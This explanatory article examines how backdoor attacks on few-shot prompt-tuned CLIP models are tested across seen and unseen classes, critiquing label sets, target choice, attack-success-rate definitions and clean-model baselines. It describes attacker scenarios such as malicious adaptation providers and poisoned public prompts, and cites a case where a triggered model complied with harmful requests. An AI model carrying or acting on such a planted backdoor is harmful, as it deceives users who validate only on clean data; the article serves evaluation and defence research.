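# Evaluating backdoor attacks on few-shot adapted models across seen and unseen classes

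## What is a backdoor in a model adapted from a few examples?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it produces an output that an attacker chose in advance. In image classification, that output is a class, called the target class. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented the first image classifiers with backdoors. Its classifier for US street signs lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean photographs, yet it classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

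Gu and his co-authors trained whole networks on full datasets. Many classifiers now start from a large pretrained model, which a developer adapts to a task with a few labelled images per class. One shot is one labelled example per class, so a 16-shot adaptation to ten classes uses 160 images. Few-shot adaptation is useful in medicine, where expert labels are scarce. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) work with pretrained models for chest X-rays and tissue slides. They report that an earlier attack on few-shot adaptation sent over 90% of triggered images to the attacker's class while accuracy on clean images stayed high, so a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

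Two numbers measure how well a backdoor attack works. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into dogs, cats and trucks, and the attacker has made "cat" the target class. A tester runs 300 untouched pictures through it, 100 of each kind, and it gets 270 right, so its clean accuracy (ACC) is 90%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 200 pictures of dogs and trucks, and the model labels 196 of them "cat", so the attack success rate (ASR) is 98%. The attacker wants both numbers to be high. The user doesn't know the trigger and can compute only the clean accuracy, which is why Khan and colleagues warn that ordinary validation on clean data tends to miss a backdoor.

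According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a backdoor attacker must tamper with the training and later add the trigger to inputs. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a doctored input that fools a model whose training was not tampered with. The distinction can blur because a trigger may also fool a clean model. Gu and colleagues already knew of single perturbations that fool clean networks on many different images, and several newer attacks compute their trigger by optimisation instead of drawing a sticker. A high ASR is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor until someone has tested the same triggered images on a clean model, whose ASR is the ASR floor.

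### How CLIP picks a class

Most of the evidence on seen and unseen classes concerns CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training moved each picture's vector closer to the vector of its own text and further from the vectors of the other texts in the batch.

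To classify, the user writes one short text per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the picture with each. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

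Here $f(x)$ is the image vector, $g(t_i)$ is the text vector for class $i$, and $K$ is the number of names in the label set, the list from which the model must choose. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the softmax separates close scores. CLIP learned it during training, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, so $\tau$ cannot fall below 0.01. With that value and some invented similarities, a picture of a dog might come out like this:

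| Class name | Cosine similarity | Divided by 0.01 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| cat | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| truck | 0.20 | 20 | 0.1% |

The similarities differ by a few hundredths, but the probabilities differ by a factor of twenty or more, so an attacker's trigger can change the model's answer by changing the similarities slightly, without making a dog look anything like a cat. If a trigger lowers the similarity to "dog" from 0.27 to 0.25 and raises the similarity to "cat" from 0.24 to 0.28, the model answers "cat" with 95% probability.

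If we add a fourth text, "a photo of a wolf", and the untriggered picture has a similarity of 0.28 to it, the wolf gets 72% and the dog 27%. This is an improvement only if the animal is a wolf. Adding the class takes no retraining and no pictures of wolves, because the text encoder produces a vector for the new name and the softmax runs over four entries instead of three. The name does have to be unambiguous, though. Radford and colleagues mention "boxer", a dog breed in one of their test sets, which the text encoder could as easily place among athletes.

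The last layer of a conventional classifier, the head, holds one weight vector for each class on a fixed list. These vectors start out random and are learned only from labelled examples, so adding a new class requires new data and more training, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*.

Because CLIP accepts new class names, a researcher can adapt it with examples of some classes and test it on others. The classes that supplied examples are called seen ("base" in many papers), and those held back for testing are called unseen ("new" or "novel"). "Unseen" refers only to the adaptation, since CLIP's 400 million training pairs may well have included many images of an unseen class such as wolves.

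*BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) says that an older attack, BadEncoder, does not generalise to unseen classes because it ends in a task-specific classifier. (Liang and colleagues use the name BadCLIP for a different attack.) This seems right about the classifier but less clearly right about the backdoor. Such a fixed head still assigns a triggered picture of an unlisted class to one of its listed classes, which may be the target class, so one could compute an ASR. Clean accuracy has no meaning for unlisted classes, since the head cannot give the correct answer.

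### Adapting CLIP by learning the prompt

The wording around the class name makes a surprising difference. On one dataset of everyday objects, Zhou and colleagues gained more than five points of accuracy by putting "a" before the name. Their method, CoOp (Context Optimization), replaces the search for good wording with training. In place of "a photo of a", the prompt for class $i$ becomes

$$t_i=(v_1,v_2,\dots,v_M,c_i)$$

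where $c_i$ is the embedding of the class name (the numbers that stand for it inside the model) and $v_1$ to $v_M$ are context vectors that need not correspond to any real words. Training adjusts the context vectors until the labelled examples come out right and leaves both encoders frozen. With four context vectors of 512 numbers each, a common setting, the whole adaptation consists of 2,048 numbers. The base version of CLIP's text encoder alone has 63 million. In the 2021 experiments, 16-shot CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets.

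All classes share the same context vectors, so a user can put the name of an unseen class after them as well as a seen one. CoOp also has a variant with separate context for each class, but it is poorly suited to unseen classes because a class without examples has no context of its own.

The learned context is the same for every image, which makes these fixed prompts. A year later the same four researchers, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, found that such context fits the seen classes too closely. Their remedy, CoCoOp, adds a small network $h_\theta$ that takes the image vector and computes a shift for the context:

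$$v_m(x)=v_m+h_\theta(x)$$

Each picture now gets its own prompts, and the text vectors change from picture to picture. The average accuracies over 11 datasets, with 16 examples for each seen class, were as follows:

| Method | Context around the class name | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | hand-written | 69.34% | 74.22% |
| CoOp | learned, fixed | 82.69% | 63.22% |
| CoCoOp | learned, image-conditioned | 80.47% | 71.69% |

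Plain CLIP received no examples from either half, yet it scores almost five points higher on the unseen one, so the unseen halves of these datasets are easier for it. Comparing methods within a column is therefore more informative than comparing one method's scores across a row. Relative to CLIP, CoOp gains 13 points on seen classes and loses 11 on unseen ones, while CoCoOp gains 11 and loses fewer than 3. This comparison slightly disadvantages the learned prompts because, as Zhou and colleagues note, CLIP's hand-written prompts had been tuned with all the test classes in view.

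These results are from 2022, but the trade-off remains. Most later methods add a penalty that holds the learned prompt close to plain CLIP. Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, measured how that penalty interacts with the training objective. In all eight combinations of dataset and method they checked, the penalty and the objective pulled the finished prompt in opposing directions. Their solution, which trains two prompts and blends them, raises the combined score for seen and unseen classes by less than one point over the previous best. Tian, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models*, argue that overfitting does not fully explain the trade-off. CLIP-like models often mistake class A for class B but rarely B for A, a bias that Tian and colleagues trace to pretraining.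 Few-shot training corrects this bias for seen classes but not for unseen ones.

Both findings matter when testing a backdoor. A backdoored prompt with 70% clean accuracy on unseen classes seems damaged compared with CLIP's 74% but nearly intact compared with CoCoOp's 72%, so the fair comparison is with a clean prompt of the same type. And if a clean model already tends to predict the target class on unseen images, some of the predictions counted as successful attacks would have occurred without a trigger.

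The kind of prompt also determines which vectors a trigger can change. With fixed prompts, the text vectors are the same for every picture, so at test time the trigger can change only the image vector. With image-conditioned prompts, the trigger also changes the context, which in turn changes the text vectors. Bai and colleagues used this method in their attack.

### Who plants the backdoor

One possible attacker tampers only with the few training examples. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, describe a practitioner who needs pictures of a rare species or disease, cannot collect enough trustworthy ones, and settles for images from a doubtful source. The pretrained model is clean and the practitioner does the training. The small training set makes this attack difficult. With five classes and five examples of each, the user has 25 pictures,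 so mislabelling one per class already poisons 20% of them. Attacks on ordinary training sets usually poison less than 10%, and anybody who looks through 25 pictures will probably notice the mislabelled ones. Liu and colleagues tried six established attacks, and none achieved both a high ASR and good clean accuracy. The model did not learn the backdoor from a few poisoned images, and adding more stopped it from learning the real classes. They then designed an attack that avoids this problem, but it assumes that the attacker knows which pretrained model and which type of few-shot method the victim will use.

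The other attacker runs the adaptation. Gu and colleagues described this arrangement in 2017. A user sends a task to an outside trainer and accepts the finished model if its accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. Prompt learning makes this arrangement cheap. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations that lack the data, computing power or expertise to adapt CLIP and so pay a provider to do it with CoCoOp. The provider controls the whole process but doesn't change either encoder, so a customer who inspects the encoders finds nothing wrong. Khan and colleagues add a variant in which the attacker uploads backdoored prompts to a public repository, such as Hugging Face, for people to download.

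The provider can adjust the prompt and the trigger together, check both scores, and deliver only when they look good. Someone who slips images into another person's training set gets one attempt and never sees the result, so an ASR of 99% from a provider attack does not show what poisoned examples alone could do.

Some recent work falls between these cases. In federated prompt tuning, many participants train prompts on private data and a server merges them. *ShadowFPT* (2026) examines a single malicious participant who optimises a trigger locally but uploads only prompt parameters. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) corrupt the pretrained model and let the victim learn a prompt without interference. The backdoor activates only when a learned prompt and the trigger are both present.

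### Why the attacker may not have the victim's classes

If the customer hands over labelled data, as in the main scenarios of Khan and Jindal, the provider has examples of every class the customer requested. The customer may still add class names after delivery, since accepting new names is much of CLIP's appeal. The uploader of a public prompt knows even less about which classes will be used. Context vectors fit in front of any class name, so whoever downloads them may use them for a task the attacker never thought of.

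Privacy and cost widen the gap between the attacker's data and the victim's. Yang and colleagues give their attacker only a "shadow" dataset that resembles the victim's. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents VLOOD, an attack on models that generate text from images. VLOOD trains on unrelated data because the attacker may have no access to the original training set. A backdoor may also have to work on pictures that belong to no class in the task. For example, in a scenario adapted from Jindal and colleagues, an intruder who wants to fool an automated entry gate needs the trigger to work on whatever the camera captures.

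Bai and colleagues represented this uncertainty with four test conditions. In each, the attacker has full knowledge of CLIP and 16 examples per class, but the source of the examples varies: the victim's own classes, other classes in the same dataset, another dataset, or a different visual domain, such as photographs when the victim has sketches. Splitting one dataset's classes into a seen half and an unseen half reproduces the second condition.

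## How is a test on seen and unseen classes built?

Bai and colleagues tested their attack in this order:

1. Take a collection of public image datasets.
2. Divide the classes of each dataset into two equal groups with no class in common, one seen and one unseen.
3. Choose a seen class as the target.
4. Adapt CLIP on 16 labelled images per seen class and plant the backdoor in the same training run.
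5. Measure clean accuracy and ASR on test images of the seen classes, then on test images of the unseen classes.
6. Train three times and average the results.

Most of this procedure predates backdoor attacks on CLIP and comes from zero-shot learning, where a model has to recognise classes for which it had no training images. Researchers in that field had already debated which class names a model may choose from and whether their "unseen" classes were really unseen. Both questions also apply to backdoor tests.

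### Origins in zero-shot learning

In the classic zero-shot test, a model learns from images of some classes (the seen classes) and then classifies images of other classes (the unseen classes), choosing only among the names of the unseen classes. In *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) called this unrealistic because it assumes that every test image comes from an unseen class. They argued for generalised zero-shot learning, in which a test image may come from a seen or an unseen class.

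Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, compared the leading methods under common rules and showed that accuracy on unseen classes depends heavily on which class names a method can choose from. One of their datasets, Animals with Attributes, has 40 seen classes and 10 unseen ones. ALE, one of the stronger methods, classified 59.9% of the unseen animals correctly when it could choose only from the 10 unseen names, but 16.8% when the 40 seen names were included. DAP, an older method, fell from 44.1% to zero. On images of seen classes, ALE scored 76.1% and DAP 88.7%, so both methods were strongly biased toward the names used in training. Xian and colleagues therefore reported accuracy on each group and the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either accuracy is low.

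Zhou and colleagues adapted this test to prompt learning in 2022, in the paper that introduced CoCoOp, and called it base-to-new generalisation. They kept the two groups of classes and the harmonic mean but gave each group its own label set, so the model chooses only among unseen classes when it classifies an image of an unseen class. In this respect their test is closer to the classic one that Chao and colleagues had criticised.

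The CoCoOp paper includes one experiment with all the class names on a single list. Plain CLIP scored 65.2% and CoCoOp 69.1%, each lower than its score on either half of the classes alone. These drops are much smaller than those reported in 2017, but they are large enough that an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the label set.

The version with separate label sets became the usual one. *Rethinking Few Shot Adaptation of Vision Language Models in Two Stages* (2025) uses it alongside a test in which the training and test classes are the same. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied it to CoCoOp, the method it was designed to demonstrate, and found that replacing the image information with fixed random noise raised accuracy on both seen and unseen classes. A good score on unseen classes is therefore evidence that a method transfers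 to new classes, but not evidence for its inventors' explanation of why it does.

### The datasets and their halves

Bai and colleagues used the same 11 datasets as the CoCoOp paper. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy Zhou and colleagues measured for plain CLIP with hand-written prompts on each half of the classes.

| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | CLIP, seen half | CLIP, unseen half |
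|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | objects and animals of all kinds | 1,000 | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| Caltech101 | everyday objects and animals | 100 | 96.8% | 94.0% |
| OxfordPets | breeds of cat and dog | 37 | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| StanfordCars | car models | 196 | 63.4% | 74.9% |
| Flowers102 | kinds of flower | 102 | 72.1% | 77.8% |
| Food101 | dishes | 101 | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 100 | 27.2% | 36.3% |
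| SUN397 | scenes, such as a cathedral or a wind farm | 397 | 69.4% | 75.4% |
| DTD | textures | 47 | 53.2% | 59.9% |
| EuroSAT | satellite images of land | 10 | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| UCF101 | human actions | 101 | 70.5% | 77.5% |

The collection's main strength is its variety, because a backdoor that works on dishes, textures and satellite images is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one kind of picture. However, the datasets differ greatly in size, and the usual average over all 11 gives EuroSAT's ten classes the same weight as ImageNet's thousand.

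The "equal" halves have the same number of classes only when the total is even. *Towards Fine Grained Adaptation* (2026) lists 47 classes for DTD and 101 for Food101, so in these datasets one half must have an extra class. The halves also differ in difficulty. CLIP scores higher on the unseen half in nine of the 11 datasets, by more than 11 points for cars.

Many prompt-learning papers share code that treats the first half of a dataset's class list as seen and the rest as unseen. Papers that use this code test on the same split, so their results are comparable. But because the split is fixed, repeating the experiment doesn't average out the effect of an unlucky split.

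With 16 examples per class, the training set has 8,000 images for the 500 seen classes of ImageNet and only 80 for the five of EuroSAT. Zhou and colleagues drew the examples at random and tested on each dataset's original test images. They chose 16 because it was the highest number in their earlier work on CoOp. Fewer examples make the attack weaker. On Caltech101, Bai and colleagues report an ASR of 88% with one example per class and 99% with 16, for seen and unseen classes combined.

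In their 2017 benchmark, Xian and colleagues insisted that researchers tune a method's settings on a third group of classes, separate from the training and test classes, because tuning on the test classes defeats the purpose of holding them back. The newer base-to-new design has only two groups, so nothing in it prevents a researcher from adjusting an attack until it does well on the unseen half.

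### Adding the target to the unseen label set

The target is a seen class, so its name is missing from the unseen label set. The model therefore cannot predict it, and even a perfect backdoor would have an ASR of zero. The tester has to add the target's name to the unseen label set before measuring ASR on unseen classes. Jindal and colleagues, who follow the same protocol, state this step explicitly.

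EuroSAT makes a convenient example because it has only ten classes. In alphabetical order, the first five are annual crop, forest, herbaceous vegetation, highway and industrial buildings. The other five are pasture, permanent crop, residential buildings, river, and sea or lake. Suppose the first five are the seen classes, the target is annual crop, and there are 100 test images of each class. The four measurements are then as follows:

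| Measurement | Label set | Images | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, seen | annual crop, forest, herbaceous vegetation, highway, industrial buildings | 500 without the trigger, from all five seen classes | the image's own class |
| ASR, seen | the same five names | 400 with the trigger, from the four seen classes other than annual crop | annual crop |
| ACC, unseen | pasture, permanent crop, residential buildings, river, sea or lake | 500 without the trigger, from all five unseen classes | the image's own class |
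| ASR, unseen | the five unseen names and annual crop | 500 with the trigger, from all five unseen classes | annual crop |

The ASR test on the seen half leaves out pictures of annual crops, the target class, because "annual crop" is the right answer for them with or without a backdoor. The test on the unseen half uses every picture, since none shows the target class. It adds only the target's name to the unseen class names, making six possible answers. A clean model must choose from the same six names for its ASR floor to be comparable.

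This step is easy to get wrong. If the test software numbers the classes of each half from zero, class 0 is annual crop on the seen half and pasture on the unseen half. A tester who counted "class 0" answers on both halves would be measuring how often the trigger makes the model answer "pasture" on the unseen half.

The BadCLIP paper is less explicit than Jindal and colleagues' paper about whether the label set includes the target's name when testing on unseen classes. Bai and colleagues write that they take the first class of the training set as the target and "use it during validation under transfer settings", which most naturally means that they add the target's name to whatever classes they test on. The instructions published with the code provide a separate script for testing on the unseen classes of Caltech101 but don't mention the label set. Still, Bai and colleagues report an average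 ASR of about 99% on unseen classes, and it is hard to see how they could have got that without the target's name in the label set.

Adding the target's name assumes that the victim's own list of classes includes it. A hired provider can ensure this by picking one of the customer's classes as the target, but someone who uploads a backdoored prompt to a public repository can't. If a person downloads the prompt to tell rivers from lakes and "annual crop" isn't on their list, the model cannot give the attacker's answer. A high ASR on the unseen half therefore supports the claim that the trigger works on new kinds of picture when the target is among the possible answers, but not the broader claim that the backdoor works in any new task.

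### Choices that change the result

Besides affecting the ASR, the extra name can only lower clean accuracy on the unseen half if the tester leaves it in place for that measurement. It is never the right answer there, and adding it doesn't change how well a picture matches the other five names. It therefore can't correct a wrong answer, but it makes a right answer wrong if "annual crop" matches the picture better than the true class does.

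Suppose a model labels 300 of the 500 unseen pictures correctly when it chooses among five names. When the target, the seen class "annual crop", is added as a sixth name, the model gives that label to 40 pictures of permanent crops, 25 of which it had labeled correctly before. Its clean accuracy drops from 60% to 55%. If a clean model makes the same 40 mistakes on the triggered pictures, the ASR floor is 8%. Older work on zero-shot learning gives some reason to expect such mistakes, since its models were strongly biased toward the names of seen classes. In a dataset with 500 unseen names, adding one more will usually make little difference.

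Neither Bai and colleagues nor Jindal and colleagues state whether the extra name was present when they measured clean accuracy on unseen classes. The accuracies that Bai and colleagues list for CLIP, CoOp and CoCoOp match those in the 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues to the second decimal, so they presumably come from there. Zhou and colleagues had no attack target, so they had no extra name to add. If Bai and colleagues tested their own model with the extra name, their comparison with these clean models overstates how much the backdoor harms clean accuracy.

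The choice of target class also matters. Bai and colleagues use the first class of each dataset by default. This convention protects them from the charge of picking the easiest target, but a class's position on a list has nothing to do with how suitable it is. On ImageNet the first class is the tench, a freshwater fish, which few other classes resemble. On EuroSAT it is annual crop, which from above looks much like permanent crop or pasture. A target that resembles the unseen classes should have a higher ASR floor, and the trigger may not have to shift the model's output as far. Tian and colleagues found that CLIP-like models often confuse two classes in only one direction, so even similar classes may not be interchangeable as source and target.

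The main results use one target class per dataset, so they cover 11 targets out of roughly 1,100 seen classes. A tester could vary the target on a small dataset with little extra computation. EuroSAT has five seen classes, so using each as the target would take five backdoored models for each random draw of examples.

Bai and colleagues average their results over three runs, as Zhou and colleagues did, and neither group gives the spread between runs in its main table. Jindal and colleagues trained one clean model and four backdoored ones, each with a different attack, for each of ten datasets (they left out cars). One of the four attacks was BadCLIP with the original settings, so their figures can serve as a check on Bai and colleagues' results. The table below compares clean accuracy on unseen classes for the four datasets where Bai and colleagues' backdoored model differs from the published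 CoCoOp figure by more than two points.

| Dataset | Clean CoCoOp, Zhou and colleagues | BadCLIP, Bai and colleagues | Difference | Clean CoCoOp, Jindal and colleagues | BadCLIP, Jindal and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 97.7% | 84.0% | −13.7 | 96.7% | 92.7% | −3.9 |
| EuroSAT | 60.0% | 53.4% | −6.6 | 47.5% | 47.9% | +0.3 |
| DTD | 56.0% | 49.8% | −6.2 | 50.5% | 43.9% | −6.6 |
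| FGVCAircraft | 23.7% | 31.8% | +8.1 | 32.0% | 31.4% | −0.6 |

In the first three columns, a backdoor appears to lower accuracy by 14 points on pets and raise it by eight on aircraft. Such a gain would be very strange, and the clean model that Jindal and colleagues trained does about as well on aircraft as either backdoored model. This suggests that the gain comes from the low 2022 baseline rather than from the backdoor. Measured against the Jindal clean model, the loss on pets shrinks to four points and the loss on satellite images disappears. The two baselines give similar losses only on textures, at six or seven points.

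The extra name could cause part of the disagreement, but it would explain only the losses, not the gain on aircraft. Chance in the choice of training images and in the training itself must also play a part. Jindal and colleagues compare models from the same team, which is an advantage, but with only one model of each kind they can't separate the effect of the backdoor from chance. A better test would train several clean and several backdoored models on the same random draws of examples, test them all with the same label set, and report the spread of results. More runs still wouldn't measure the effect of the split or the target, because both stay the same from run to run.

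### What "unseen" means for a pretrained model

Xian and colleagues also found that many of the classes their field treated as unseen had appeared in earlier training. The methods they compared used image features from a network already trained to recognise the 1,000 main classes of ImageNet. Those 1,000 included six of the ten unseen classes in Animals with Attributes, such as the leopard and the giant panda. They also included seven of the 12 unseen classes in a small dataset of objects, six of 72 in a dataset of scenes, and one of 50 in a dataset of birds.

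Every method did better on the overlapping classes than on the others. Xian and colleagues then drew up new splits in which no unseen class appeared among the 1,000. ALE's accuracy on the unseen animals fell from 78.6% to 59.9%. Its accuracy on the birds, where there had been almost no overlap, rose from 53.2% to 54.9%. The new splits contain different animals, some of which may be harder to classify, but the contrast with the birds makes prior exposure the more likely cause.

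Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for CLIP, because the company has not published the training pairs. The collection is also so broad that very few common classes might be missing from it. CLIP gets 97% on the unseen half of the pet breeds without any labelled examples, which would be hard to explain if its training data had no pictures of those breeds paired with their names.

Despite CLIP's prior exposure to the "unseen" classes, the test is a fair way to check whether an attacker can succeed without examples of the victim's classes. Real victims will mostly work with classes that CLIP already knows, and attacker and victim start from the same pretrained model. The test is much weaker evidence that a backdoor would work on something new to CLIP itself, such as a product released after its training. Bai and colleagues optimise the trigger through CLIP's image encoder, which already represents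 the "unseen" breeds and dishes in an orderly way. The same trigger may not shift the encoder's representation of an unfamiliar object as reliably.

Among the 11 datasets, the closest to a test of this are those on subjects CLIP handles badly, such as aircraft models and satellite images. But low accuracy on these may only mean that the classes look alike. A cleaner test would use objects that did not exist when OpenAI collected CLIP's training data.

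## How are clean accuracy and attack success counted and weighed?

Clean accuracy is simple to count. For a model $f$ and a test set $D$ of untriggered images $x$ with true classes $y$, the formula is

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Every image counts once, so a class with many test images affects the result more than a class with few.

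Attack success rate is harder to define than clean accuracy because researchers disagree about which triggered images to count. That choice alone can change the rate by ten percentage points or more.

### Which triggered images count

The broadest definition of attack success rate (ASR) includes every triggered image. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines ASR as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses a similar formula for language models. Neither definition excludes inputs for which the attacker's target is also the correct answer, so if the target is "cat", a triggered picture of a cat that the model labels "cat" can count as a successful attack.

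To measure attack success, *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) counts only images whose true class is not the target. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper about removing backdoors, also excludes images that the model misclassifies without the trigger.

Suppose the earlier classifier of dogs, cats and trucks had a weaker backdoor. A tester runs all 300 pictures through the classifier twice, first without the trigger and then with it.

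| True class | Answer without the trigger | Pictures | Of these, "cat" with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | dog | 85 | 51 |
| dog | cat | 12 | 12 |
| dog | truck | 3 | 2 |
| truck | truck | 95 | 57 |
| truck | cat | 2 | 2 |
| truck | dog | 3 | 2 |
| cat | cat (90) or another class (10) | 100 | 98 |

Clean accuracy is still 90%. If $T(x)$ is the image with the trigger and $t$ is the target class, the three definitions of ASR give these results:

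| Images in the count | Formula | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| all triggered images | $P(f(T(x))=t)$ | 224 / 300 | 74.7% |
| true class is not the target | $P(f(T(x))=t \mid y\neq t)$ | 126 / 200 | 63.0% |
| true class is not the target, and the model was right without the trigger | $P(f(T(x))=t \mid y\neq t,\ f(x)=y)$ | 108 / 180 | 60.0% |

Including 98 pictures of cats inflates the 74.7% figure. The 63.0% figure still includes 14 pictures of dogs and trucks that the model classified as cats even without the trigger. The DHBE definition removes those 14, but it also discards six other misclassified pictures, four of which the model classified as cats once the trigger was added.

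*Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) uses another variant. It compares two versions of a model on the same images and counts those that only the second version assigns to the target. It excludes target-class images from the numerator but divides by the whole test set. If we treat the answers without and with the trigger as the two versions, the table above gives 112 out of 300, or 37%. Even a perfect backdoor could reach only 62% on this measure.

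Counting attack success over all images can inflate the result on seen classes but not on unseen ones, because only the seen half contains images of the target class. The first two definitions therefore agree only on the unseen half. Suppose a backdoor redirects 80% of non-target images in both halves of EuroSAT, the satellite dataset with five seen classes of equal size in our earlier example. If all the triggered images of the target class keep their label, attack success over all images would be 84% on the seen half and 80% on the unseen half. The backdoor would appear four points weaker on unseen classes, even though it redirects non-target images equally often in both halves. With the 500 seen classes of ImageNet, the difference would be only 0.04 points.

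The DHBE definition instead discards too many images when the dataset is difficult. The backdoored model of Bai and colleagues classified only 31.8% of unseen aircraft correctly, so this definition would discard more than two thirds of the test images. Two models with different accuracies would also be tested on different images, which might explain a difference in their ASR. Counting all non-target images avoids both problems. It includes some ordinary errors, but the tester can measure those separately.

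### What a clean model does with the same images

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured those errors for an attack called FLIP, which changes training labels but not images. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and tested one source class at a time. A model trained on correct labels classified 1 of 1,000 triggered trucks as deer (0.1%) and 61 of 1,000 triggered dogs as cats (6.1%). These rates are the ASR floors for the two pairs. An ASR of 6% would therefore be a sign of a weak backdoor for trucks classified as deer, but no evidence of one for dogs classified as cats.

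FLIP raised the two rates to 99.7% and 94.7%, so the floor hardly matters when judging the undefended attack. It matters more for weak attacks and for strong ones that a defence has mostly removed. Dey and Islam's two floors also show why a single average floor for a target class can be misleading. Dogs look more like cats than trucks do, so a floor averaged over many source classes may be low even when one of them contributes many errors.

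The floor can be high because similar classes are confused, but also because of the trigger itself, especially if the attacker optimised it. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor by changing the weights of a finished classifier, then optimise a trigger for it. They ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered images, with ten random seeds for each experiment. The clean models' attack success rates ranged from 0% for one pair of blood-cell types to 96% for one pair of tissue classes, where the trigger almost always worked without a backdoor.

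High floors also occur with simple triggers. In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) used white squares and random coloured patterns. One of their attacks, which poisoned an image encoder's pretraining data, reached an ASR of 53.0% on CIFAR-10. The clean model's rate was already 50.2%, so the poisoning added only 2.8 points. Reporting the ASR without the clean model's rate would greatly overstate the attack's effect.

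Some other floors in the same study are 10.00% on datasets with ten classes and 1.00% on a dataset with 100. Each class makes up that share of the test images, which suggests that Shen and colleagues counted images from the target class. The clean model used for the CIFAR-10 floor was right 88% of the time, so if its errors were spread evenly, it would assign between 1% and 2% of the images from other classes to the target class. A floor therefore has to use the same definition as the ASR it is compared with.

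*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that write text about images, instead uses as its baseline how often the backdoored model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour without the trigger. One such behaviour is complying with harmful requests, which the unattacked LLaVA-1.5 model already did in 35.6% of tests. After an attack with a small image patch as the trigger, the rate was 26.1% without the patch and 32.3% with it. The patch appears to add six points, but the triggered rate is still below the unattacked model's rate.

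Comparing one model's results with and without the trigger shows what the trigger does to that model, but an ordinary adversarial example would also show an effect in this comparison. Comparing a clean and a backdoored model on the same triggered images shows what the tampering added. This second comparison matters more for attacks on CLIP with optimised triggers, such as the one by Bai and colleagues. A thorough tester would report all four rates, covering both models with and without the trigger, since running a model on a few thousand more images takes very little compute compared with training it.

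### Correcting ASR for the floor

Subtracting the floor from the ASR gives how many percentage points the backdoor added. But a backdoor cannot add 60 points when the floor is already 50%, so it may be fairer to report the added points as a share of the most it could have added.

Let $F$ be the floor. Suppose that the images which the clean model sends to the target still go there in the backdoored model, and that the backdoor captures a share $s$ of the rest. Then

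$$\text{ASR}=F+(1-F)\,s \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad s=\frac{\text{ASR}-F}{1-F}$$

A score of 0 means the backdoor added nothing, and a score of 1 means it captured every image it could. For Shen and colleagues' attack, the score is $(0.530-0.502)/(1-0.502)$, or about 6%, which describes the attack much better than 53% does.

The correction can also affect conclusions about defences. Dey and Islam tested an audit that deletes suspicious training images before the model is retrained. For dogs and cats, it reduced the ASR from 94.7% to 24.3%, or 19.4% after correction. For two other pairs, the ASR after the audit was 24.4% and 24.6%. Dey and Islam concluded that the three results were effectively the same, although they had warned that rates for different pairs are not comparable without the floor. If the floor for cars and trucks were 2%, the corrected result for that pair would be 23%,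 almost four points above the one for dogs and cats. The results for dogs and cats vary by about 2.5 points between runs, so the three may well be equal, but the raw figures aren't enough to tell.

The corrected score becomes unreliable when the floor is high. Here it is for four of the experiments by Eggen and colleagues, two on CIFAR-10 and two on medical images:

| Source → target | Floor | ASR | Points added | Corrected score |
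|---|---|---|---|---|
| basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% | 89 | 89% |
| ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 60 | 90% |
| automobile → truck | 91% | 95% | 4 | 44% |
| adipose tissue → background | 96% | 100% | 4 | 100% |

The last two backdoors in the table each added four points, but the last one gets a perfect score and the other gets less than half that. The backdoor that added 89 points gets the second-lowest score.

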